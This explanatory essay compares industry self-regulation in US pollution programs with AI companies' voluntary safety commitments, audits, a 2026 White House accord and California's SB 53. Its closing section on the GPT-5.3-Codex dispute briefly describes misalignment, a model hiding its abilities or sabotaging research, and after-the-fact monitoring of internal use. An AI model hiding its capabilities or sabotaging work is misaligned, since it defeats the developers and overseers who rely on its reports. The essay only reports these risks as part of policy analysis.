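In 1993 President Clinton promised to bring US greenhouse gas emissions back to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration was considering limits with tradable credits. Electric utilities, which were among the largest emitters, negotiated a voluntary program, the Climate Challenge, with the Department of Energy. Each utility chose its own commitment for 2000 and reported its progress every year. It faced no penalty for falling short and could leave at any time.

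The department and the utilities were both open about wanting to preempt a law. The department wrote on its website that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation". The president of the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, said the industry would continue its programs "while opposing government and international mandates". The department also suggested that emissions cuts might earn credit under a later law, which gave utilities that had already made cuts a reason to record them.

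Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large utilities that together produced 61% of US electricity. They classed the 62 that enrolled at an official ceremony in March 1995 as early joiners. Another 21 joined between late 1995 and the end of 1998, and 49 never joined. The early joiners had also spent over a year helping to negotiate the program's rules, so they differed from the late joiners in more than when they enrolled.

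Delmas and Montes-Sancho measured carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity from 1996 to 2000, so a utility couldn't look cleaner just by producing less power. Utilities that joined early might have cut their emissions without the program. To account for this selection effect, the researchers first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, join late or stay out, based on its political surroundings, size, trade association membership and other traits. They then tested whether these estimated probabilities, rather than the utilities' actual decisions, were linked to lower emissions, adjusting for other differences such as plant age and fossil fuel use.

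| Group | Estimated difference from utilities that stayed out (tons of CO2 per MWh) | Standard error | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early joiners | −0.486 | 0.180 | Yes, at the 1% level |
| Late joiners | +0.194 | 0.223 | No |
| All participants | −0.055 | 0.152 | No |

Delmas and Montes-Sancho conclude that early joiners cooperated substantively, while late joiners were more likely to cooperate only symbolically, by signing up without improving. Participants as a whole did no better than non-participants, so you could tell little about a utility's performance from its membership unless you also knew when it joined. The study included only 21 late joiners, so its estimate for that group is imprecise, and they may have made moderate cuts that it couldn't detect.

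Delmas and Montes-Sancho's estimate of the early joiners' advantage looks too large. In their example, a utility that emitted 0.69 tons per MWh in 1996, the national average, would emit 0.204 tons in 2000 if it joined early. That 70% fall is hard to believe when the average utility in the sample got 78% of its power from fossil fuels. They give the decrease as 14.1%, which is one-fifth of 70%, so it may be a yearly average over the five years.

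It is also unclear whether early joiners improved or had been cleaner all along, because the analysis explains emission levels from 1996 onward and includes no measure from before the program. The method also assumes that political pressure affected emissions only by getting utilities to join. If environmentally minded states pushed their utilities to cut emissions in other ways, the analysis would wrongly attribute those cuts to early joining. The study is therefore better evidence that early joiners performed well than that joining early caused their performance.

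### What set the early joiners apart

Early joiners were under more political pressure. They tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted more often for environmental measures, and they spent more on cases before regulators. Trade association members had about 2.4 times the odds of joining early rather than staying out, and utilities among the four largest sellers in their state had about 2.8 times the odds. Early joiners had also invested more in air pollution controls beforehand than utilities that never joined, while late joiners had invested less.

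Some institutional theorists expect the first adopters of a practice to choose it because it works, and later ones to adopt it because others expect them to. Here the first adopters faced the most outside pressure and still seem to have performed best. An early commitment made under pressure, like Google's in 2018, is therefore not necessarily empty, and the same is true of one meant to prevent a law. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, an industry has to actually restrain itself to prevent a campaign, and the utilities most exposed to regulation had the most reason to do so.

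Late joiners had different incentives. Nine months after the ceremony, a nonprofit put Virginia Power on its list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because the utility had not joined the program, so staying out could now damage a utility's reputation. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that participants had committed to almost half of the emissions cuts the United States had pledged in 1992. From then on, a utility could join, share the credit and assume the program would succeed without its help.

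Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that early joiners may have tolerated this because a scheme with everyone in it was worth more than a smaller one whose members all made real cuts. Survey experiments by Malhotra and colleagues support this reasoning, since full participation reduced demand for a law much more than depth did.

The study does not cover the utilities' individual lobbying or whether the program prevented a law, so it can't show whether the early joiners were also the more effective lobbyists.

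### Fewer inspections for volunteers

The Environmental Protection Agency started its 33/50 program in 1991. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. The agency could not enforce these targets. It invited 10,167 firms, and about one in eight (1,294) joined. Officially, joining brought no relief from normal enforcement.

Innes and Sam tested that claim with data from 1989 to 1995 on 319 manufacturing firms and their 1,257 facilities. They estimate that by 1995 joining had reduced the chance of an inspection at a firm's facilities by 26% and the chance of an enforcement action by 44%. Firms that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 were about 12 percentage points more likely to join, which suggests that firms expected this reward.

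Such a difference in inspections could distort a compliance record considerably. Suppose participants and non-participants break the law equally often, and inspectors catch 100 violators among the non-participants. If inspectors make 26% fewer visits to an equal number of participants, they will catch only about 74 violators among them.

The pollution data don't have this problem, because companies reported their own releases to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. Innes and Sam estimate that the program cut participants' releases by more than 45% of their average 1990 level, with at least 70% of the effect in the first year. Between 1988 and 1990, participants had cut their releases by 18.5%, compared with 35.5% among firms that later stayed out, so they weren't just claiming credit for earlier progress. But their smaller earlier cuts may also mean that they had more cheap reductions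 left to make.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions about 33/50. Innes and Sam cite one study that found a reduction of less than 19% and another that found none after adjusting for trends over time. More broadly, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some researchers consider voluntary pollution programs quite effective, while others consider them ineffective or even counterproductive. A 2007 review in the magazine Resources looked at several programs and concluded that "truly convincing evidence of dramatic environmental improvements is lacking".

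Innes and Sam looked only at firms that the EPA invited in 1991 and did not compare early joiners with later ones. Their study is therefore more useful as a warning about compliance records than as evidence about early adoption.

### A code without penalties

The chemical industry began Responsible Care in 1989 in response to the Bhopal disaster. Favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The program's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. One code, for example, required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much. Companies assessed their own progress, and in the program's first decade the trade association expelled none for falling short. One of the association's board members described this approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

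King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used data on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and judged each facility against others of similar size in the same line of business. Members did not improve faster than non-members. In the simpler analysis they improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between companies.

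The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so many members could truthfully have reported large improvements. But the comparison with non-members casts doubt on the program, because after 1990 non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, the program did some good that this comparison can't show.

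Members also polluted more than other firms of their size and sector when the program began. They may have joined for protection from criticism, or they may have reported their emissions more carefully. Companies that joined later were much like the founding members, and King and Lenox found no sign that heavy polluters were rushing to join.

The sample included 130 Responsible Care participants in 1990 and 160 by 1996, so the results mostly reflect the conduct of early joiners and therefore conflict with the finding on utilities. This is possibly because the trade association required its members to join the program, so a founding participant may have only stayed in an association it already belonged to. Each utility, or its parent company, had to sign its own agreement with the government. Early adoption probably reveals more about a company when it required a separate decision.

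*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a later study, used data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms, and a different method to correct for firms' choice to join. Vidovic and colleagues list it with King and Lenox among the studies suggesting that such programs may be counterproductive. Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory for all participants in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

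### When promises led to better compliance

The studies of utilities and chemical companies measured pollution, which depends mostly on whether companies follow through on their commitments. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined when a facility's promise to regulate itself led to better legal compliance practices and results. They studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

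Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep it.

If the facilities that keep their promises are the ones that already obeyed the law, a regulator may learn more from a facility's past conduct than from its promises. In that case, self-regulation also works least well for the companies that most need to improve.

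Close surveillance helped companies keep their promises, but participants in the 33/50 program were apparently rewarded with less of it. An agency that offers fewer inspections to attract volunteers may make those volunteers less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

The result on threats seems to conflict with the Climate Challenge, where the utilities under the most political pressure performed best, but the two kinds of pressure were different. The utilities faced a possible industry-wide law and could hope to prevent it by showing that voluntary cuts worked. A facility that regulators have explicitly threatened may promise to improve mainly to end the dispute. Regulators are also more likely to threaten facilities that are already doing badly.

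### Conditions for real improvement

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects US nuclear plants. They cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute has twice given its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

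| Scheme | Outside monitoring | Penalty for falling short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Challenge | The government reviewed utilities' own reports | None | Lower emissions among early joiners, but no overall difference from non-participants |
| 33/50 | Companies reported releases to a public register | None | Disputed, with estimates from no effect to a cut of over 45% |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Public register of releases, but companies assessed their own use of the codes | Expulsion, which the association never used | No faster improvement than non-members |
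| Nuclear institute | Industry inspections, backed by the regulator's own | The regulator could order a shutdown | Lower accident risk, in Rees's judgment |

The comparison suggests that monitoring works better when somebody can act on the results. Data on chemical companies' releases were public throughout the 1990s, but members of Responsible Care still improved no faster than other companies. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programs rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. He added that these programs need impartial checks, often by third parties, and a way to revise their rules.

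Demanding goals may matter as well. According to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), Nicole Darnall and a colleague pooled nine earlier studies of voluntary programs and found disappointing results that seemed related to weak goals. Darnall pointed out that companies outside a program may set tougher goals than its members have to meet.

However, no study here changed one condition while holding the others constant. The nuclear industry had a powerful regulator, but it also had few companies and little competition, so a company that spent more on safety had less reason to fear losing business to a careless rival. The threat of a shutdown may explain only part of the industry's success.

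### How well the comparison fits AI

As in earlier industries, the first AI companies to adopt principles may do so because they are famous and politically exposed, and later ones may join because staying out looks bad. Jennifer Nash writes that US trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that people or the government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Many people now have similar worries about AI.

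Measurement is a much bigger problem. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because US chemical companies were among the most closely measured. Even with that data, they had to decide how to compare a pound of arsenic with a pound of rubbing alcohol. They used the official thresholds for reporting spills, which are one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol. Another toxicity scale was only weakly correlated with theirs but led to the same findings.

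Fairness in AI has no agreed measure, and the choice of measure can reverse the result. Suppose a bank's model approves the same share of loan applicants in two groups but rejects reliable borrowers more often in one of them. The model passes a test of equal approval rates but fails a test of equal treatment of reliable borrowers. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether the bank had kept a promise to be fair, even with complete data.

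Safety is also difficult to measure because the worst accidents are rare, so a few years without one is little evidence of how careful a company is. King and Lenox left accidents out of their study for this reason and used routine releases of toxic chemicals instead. For some AI risks, such as help with building a biological weapon, it is hard to think of a routine harm to measure instead. Researchers can test how much help a model gives, but companies and outside evaluators may choose different tests.

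AI products also change too quickly for the same kind of comparison. Many of the power plants a utility ran in 1995 were still operating in 2000, so researchers could track the utility's emissions from year to year. An AI developer may replace its main model within months. If the new model gives fewer dangerous answers, the company's principles might be the reason, but so might a better training method that every developer has adopted. The dangerous answers it still gives may also do more harm.

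It is also harder to compare AI companies that adopted principles with those that did not. Starting in 1987, two years before Responsible Care, companies above a certain size had to report to the Toxics Release Inventory, whether or not they later joined the program. AI companies had no similar duty before they published their first principles, and those that published none may also have disclosed the least about their conduct. There are also few late joiners to study. Delmas and Montes-Sancho could say little with confidence about 21 of them, and the Seoul commitments have only four.

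Researchers can more easily check whether an AI company took the steps it promised, such as publishing a safety framework or running a test before release, than measure how safe its products are. But Responsible Care's codes also consisted of steps, and a company could carry out many of them without reducing its pollution any faster than its competitors. An AI company could likewise take every step it promised and still have products no safer than anyone else's.

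## Audits of whether AI companies kept their promises

Since 2021 several groups of researchers have checked whether AI companies took the steps they had promised, such as publishing a report or setting up a committee. In the two datasets that include dates, companies that signed up or published principles early look better than those that did so later. Much of the difference is probably due to the kinds of companies that moved early, and researchers can count only what companies choose to publish.

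### The White House commitments of 2023

The most detailed audit covers the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. All 16 made essentially the same eight commitments:

- attack their own models in search of dangerous behavior ("red-teaming")
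- share information about risks with governments and other companies
- protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognize AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- research the risks to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people learn about it

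Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 smaller promises. A company got one point for each promise that its own published documents showed it had kept, and nothing otherwise. The evidence runs to the end of 2024.

One of the 30 points comes from a phrase about "empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team publicly and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. A company that gave its team real power but never wrote about it would not have earned the point. Only Google and Inflection did, and both described safety assessments before launch and teams that could block malicious users. OpenAI, which had the highest total score, missed this point.

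Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, about one in four, and the whole group then settled those by discussion. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. They did worst on protecting model weights, for which the paper gives two averages, 17% and 23%. The averages differ only because Palantir has zero in one version and full marks in the other. Depending on the version, ten or eleven companies had published no evidence of any of the three security measures.

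Companies may have good reason to withhold some of this information, since a detailed description of a security system could help an attacker. Some of the companies also develop few models, so they have few weights to protect. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each documented two of the three measures, so a leading developer can evidently disclose something about its security without revealing too much.

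Other points were easy to get. Every company got one for joining a forum on safety standards, because all 16 belonged to the same government-run consortium. Eight companies got all four points for labeling AI-generated content because they didn't make audio or image models and so had nothing to label. Inflection got four of its 11 points this way.

A less formal check gave similar results. Wang, Huang and colleagues report that a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress after a year, and six replied. She found evidence of red-teaming, labeling and safety research, but less evidence that the companies shared information or rewarded outsiders who reported flaws.

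### Why the first signatories scored higher

Companies that signed in July 2023 scored much better than those that signed later.

| When the company signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13% |
| All later signatories | 9 | 41% |

The oddities in the scoring don't explain this gap. Without the commitments on model weights and on labeling content, the July group would average 68% and the September group 40%. Extra time is not a good explanation either, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. (Apple had only five.)

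Wang, Huang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's existing business. The wording of the July text supports this. It applied only to models more powerful than any then available, and the available models it listed (GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2) were all made by companies that signed that month. A promise to test new chatbots for dangerous abilities is less relevant to the main products of September signers such as Adobe (design software), Salesforce (customer management software) and Nvidia (chips).

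Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers that publishes technical guidance, partly to help companies keep their voluntary commitments. These six averaged 74%. Inflection, a much smaller company and the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 37%, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but its score is what we would expect if size and line of business mattered more than the date of signing. Size alone didn't ensure a high score, since Nvidia scored 50% and Apple 13%.

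The audit also can't show whether signing changed anything, because nobody had scored the companies on the same 30 points before July 2023. Some signatories may already have been doing most of what they promised. Wang, Huang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, so that outsiders can see what the commitment changed.

Even so, the July 2023 signatories would have been a good guess for which companies would document their safety work.

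### Early and late adopters among 200 technology companies

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that rates large companies, has a bigger dataset. It assesses 200 influential technology companies, and its *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) reports that 33 of them had public AI principles in 2021, 52 in 2023 and 71 in 2024. For each of the 71, the Alliance recorded the year of adoption, whether a committee oversaw ethical AI, and whether the company described how it put ethical AI into practice. The table below counts those entries, with "early" meaning adoption by the end of 2020.

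| Year of adoption | Companies | Had an oversight committee | Described how they apply their principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 (early) | 21 | 16 (76%) | 13 (62%) |
| 2021–2022 | 28 | 19 (68%) | 9 (32%) |
| 2023–2024 | 22 | 6 (27%) | 7 (32%) |
| All later adopters | 50 | 25 (50%) | 16 (32%) |

The difference in committees seems to be mostly due to how long companies have had to form one. Companies that adopted principles in 2021 or 2022 were almost as likely to have a committee as the early adopters, and the low figure for later adopters comes from the most recent ones. Of the nine companies that adopted principles in 2024, only the Japanese firm Rakuten had a committee when the data came out that September.

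Time since adoption explains less of the difference in whether companies described how they applied their principles. Companies that adopted principles in 2021 or 2022 had had about two years or more to do this, but they were half as likely to have done it as the early adopters and no more likely than companies that adopted principles later.

Pressure from investors may be part of the reason. In September 2022 the Alliance launched a coalition of 32 investors who pressed 44 technology companies to publish AI principles, which was the campaign's only goal at first. Within a year and a half, 19 of the companies had published their first principles, and some acknowledged that the campaign had prompted or hastened the decision. A company that writes principles because its shareholders want a document may well stop once it has one. But the Alliance is reporting on its own campaign, and some of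 the 19 would probably have published anyway, because ChatGPT launched during the same period.

The groups differ in industry as well as timing. Thirteen of the 21 early adopters were telecom operators, compared with nine of the 50 later ones. Among telecom operators, similar shares of early and later adopters had a committee (8 of 13 and 5 of 9). The other eight early adopters were large software and electronics companies such as Microsoft, Samsung and SAP, and all eight had a committee. Two of the early entries, Orange and its Senegalese subsidiary Sonatel, also rely on the same document.

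The adoption dates are also debatable. The Alliance dates Amazon's principles to 2023, Apple's to 2024 and Meta's to 2021, but in 2016 all three helped found the Partnership on AI, a coalition whose members commit to a set of AI principles. Counting them as early adopters would change the percentages only slightly.

World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, a newer edition covering 2025, reports that 77 of the 200 companies had AI principles. Nine had published them for the first time, down from 19 the year before. Only 24 explained how they governed AI internally. The edition doesn't give adoption years, so it can't update the comparison.

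None of the 200 companies showed that it had comprehensively assessed its AI's effects on human rights. In the 2024 table, 16 companies had a "yes" for carrying out such assessments. The drop is mostly because the Alliance has since made its criteria stricter.

### What other studies found about practice

De Laat (2021), in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, searched the web for evidence that 24 AI companies were carrying out the principles they had endorsed. Fourteen had taken no concrete public steps to change how they governed AI, and half had produced no training materials or courses for their staff.

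Google, Microsoft and IBM were far ahead of the rest. They had large training programs and had released free software for finding bias in AI models, explaining their decisions and protecting people's data. De Laat concluded that these three weren't ethics washing. But none had a standing group of outside advisers, which he took as a sign that they didn't much want to share influence.

De Laat's results also show how much an audit depends on where the auditor looks. He had put IBM in the top three, but the World Benchmarking Alliance gave it a "no" on whether it describes how it applies its principles. He found nothing published by Samsung, Sony or Deutsche Telekom, but the Alliance later gave all three a "yes" both for having a committee and for describing how they apply their principles. The three companies may have improved in the meantime. They may also have published in Korean, Japanese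 or German, which de Laat would have missed because he searched only in English.

Bughin's *Doing versus saying* (2024) examines decoupling in large global firms and finds that only a small minority had put responsible AI into practice extensively. Social pressure was linked to designing policies rather than carrying them out, while competitive pressure was linked to carrying them out. This fits the legitimacy explanation for AI principles, because a company can answer public criticism by publishing a document, but a customer choosing between suppliers may want to know how the product was tested. Firms with better data, systems and AI staff also did more at every stage, so a company's ability to keep its promises may matter as much as its sincerity.

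The largest survey, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), covers public information on 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. Most of these companies use AI rather than develop it. About 44% had publicly reported an AI strategy, and 40% reported oversight by a board or committee. But only 12% reported a policy to ensure that a person oversees AI systems, and 72% reported no assessment of AI's impact.

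These gaps aren't necessarily broken promises, because the researchers based their questions on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which many of the companies may never have promised to follow. The survey is better evidence that companies set up committees more readily than they set rules for particular systems. It also weakly supports the idea that companies prepare for regulation. Only 13% of the companies said their strategy followed a formal framework for governing AI, but just over half of those named the EU's AI Act.

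Moreno and Aaronson compared what the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok said about responsible AI with what they did. According to George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025), only Google and OpenAI mentioned responsible AI or something similar on their websites. None of the four companies explained on its website how responsible AI affected its chatbot's design or who was accountable for harm. In the technical documents of three of the companies, terms related to responsible AI made up 0.004% of the text.

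The missing information about accountability matters, but the word count is weak evidence because an engineer can describe a test for bias in detail without using the phrase "responsible AI". Moreno and Aaronson also asked the chatbots about fairness and democratic values and got vague answers. The university's summary suggests this means the chatbots were not trained on these principles, but a chatbot's answers are not reliable evidence of how its developer trained it. Google and OpenAI were among the best performers in the White House audit, so the two studies measured different things.

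### The Seoul commitments and rewritten frameworks

The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were easier to check because one of them had a deadline. The 16 original signatories included Samsung, the French developer Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai, as well as the leading American companies. They promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.

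By METR's count, at least eight of the 20 signatories still had no published framework in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Some of them may have stopped building frontier models, which would make the failure less serious. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and said it would revise it within three months, but didn't publish the final version until August 2025.

In other cases, whether a company kept its promise depends on how one reads the promise. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Google explained that the first release was experimental. A group of 60 British parliamentarians called the delay a breach of the Seoul commitments, which include being open about a model's risks. Their complaint had some merit because the public could already use the model, but the commitments don't say how soon a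 report must appear.

Companies have also rewritten the frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 version lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly announce any adjustment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. It argued that a pause by one company would not make the world safer if its competitors carried on.

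Anthropic and OpenAI both cite competitors in their explanations, as the free-rider problem would predict. They may be right, but they already had competitors when they wrote the earlier versions. A promise that a company will keep only while its rivals do the same is much weaker than it looks, unless the company states that condition at the start.

After a company revises its framework, an auditor might find several breaches of the previous version but none of the current one. It would be fairer to report both results and to note separately whether each revision made the framework stricter or looser. Some revisions add duties, as Google's did in February 2025.

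### How audits reward disclosure and vague promises

All of these audits rely mainly on what companies publish, so a company's score depends on what it discloses as well as what it does. If two developers protect their model weights equally well but only one publishes details, that one scores higher. Early adopters have had more time to publish documents and are often large firms with staff to write them, so audits may make them look better than they are.

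Scores also depend on what the auditors count as keeping a promise. Meta said it had met the White House commitment on sharing information by publishing details of its models' abilities and limitations, but Wang, Huang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. They did give Meta credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They deliberately credited useful steps even when a company's other behavior contradicted them. A score of 67% therefore doesn't mean that Meta kept two-thirds of its promises.

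Precise promises are also easier to break. An auditor can prove that a company broke its word if it promised to run ten named tests before each release and skipped one. The auditor can't prove this about a company that promised to "test responsibly" and ran only three tests, a third as many as the first company. If companies expect bad publicity from such findings, they have a reason to be vague, which may be a drawback of auditing promises.

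Audits could make early adopters look worse than later ones if the early adopters made more specific promises, because an audit would find broken promises more often. Nobody has measured whether this effect is larger or smaller than the advantage early adopters get from publishing more. Researchers could give each company two scores, one for how many of its promises are specific enough to check and another for how many of those it kept. A company with vague principles would then do badly on the first score instead of escaping the audit.

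### The 2026 accord and its deadlines

Companies have now promised to let outsiders look at more than published documents. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. The accord calls for four layers of control over frontier models, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an independent outsider to check it too, and have an independent board committee oversee all of it.

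The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on five in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The last column of the table is an assessment of how an outsider could check each deadline.

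| Deadline | Promise | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company or the auditor announces it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes, because the promise is to make an announcement |
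| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the accord | Only if the company reports the meeting |

The promise about board committees is the weakest. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits each company only to "aim to have" the meeting by that date, so a company that missed it could say it had tried. As Stan points out, the auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the five deadlines is for publishing what they find. The public may therefore know in February 2027 that all six companies have hired an auditor, but not what any auditor has found.

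The accord makes a better study possible. Five of its six signatories (all but xAI) also signed the 2023 commitments, so researchers have scores for them from the end of 2024. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but not in 2026. Researchers could score all seven companies again on the same 30 points and see whether the five that signed the accord improved more than the two that didn't. The comparison would be very small, but unlike the existing audits, it would include a measurement from before the accord.

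## What happened when voluntary promises became law

The White House accord of 2026 created no legal duties, but California had already made some promises of this kind enforceable. The state's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves. The European Union has binding rules for AI models and a voluntary code that companies can sign to show they are following those rules. New York City requires employers to have their hiring software audited, but leaves them to judge whether the law covers it.

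### How SB 53 makes a company's own text binding

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and comply with a safety framework and review it at least once a year. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Brookings describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can monitor and the state can enforce.

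The law leaves much of the content to the companies, which can fill in the requirements as they establish best practices, in the words of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025). The same conduct can therefore be legal for one company and illegal for another. If two developers each release a model without an outside review, but only one had promised such a review in its framework, only that one has broken its framework and therefore the law.

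A company that wrote a detailed framework years before its competitors may therefore face a stricter legal standard than they do. But it can also lower that standard, because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, summed up the law as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

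The state attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or sooner if someone's life is in danger. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), these incidents include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model.

### The first year under SB 53

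The main review of the law so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published about a year after the bill was signed. The title refers to the law's approach, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies then check what the companies say about those practices.

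So far, officials have trusted companies more than they have verified what companies do. Singer and colleagues write that California still has to make basic choices about implementing the law, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also say the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and enough information about serious incidents. Without these, officials would struggle to tell whether a company follows its framework or only says it does.

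The report still calls the law a critical first step, partly because it produces evidence that later laws can use, and notes that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The report also discloses that some contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's writers, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. These moves are a reason for some caution about the report's favorable view of the approach, though they are also to be expected in a field with few experts.

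Singer and colleagues wrote their report mainly to guide implementation, so it is more useful for understanding the law than for ranking companies by compliance. Most of the public evidence about particular companies comes from disputes, and the best-documented disputes involve OpenAI.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first dispute began about five weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework's safeguards for High models include protections against misalignment, in which a model works against its developer's intentions, for example by hiding its abilities or sabotaging research.

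The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without the misalignment safeguards in place and may therefore have violated SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

The disagreement is mostly about whether OpenAI's framework required safeguards for every model with High cybersecurity capability, or only for those that also had long-range autonomy. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous on this point. It said it had meant to require the safeguards before internal use only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex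 lacked this ability, so it didn't think the safeguards were required.

OpenAI may be telling the truth when it says it meant its criteria to include a second condition, but the public had only the published wording to go on. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

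OpenAI's reading also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on its own experts' judgment and on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. The same document reports that US government testers saw the model keep making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. That makes the company's conclusion less secure, though it doesn't prove the model could have operated alone for long periods.

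OpenAI had been more cautious about cybersecurity. It also lacked definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold in that area, but treated the model as High because it could not rule this out. If OpenAI had applied the same rule to autonomy, it might have had to adopt the safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI would have a weak defense. It was monitoring its internal use of the model, but the checks ran after the fact, and it conceded that they did not prevent harm well enough to meet its own standard for a report on internal safeguards. However, OpenAI published these weaknesses itself, so it would be hard to accuse it of concealing them.

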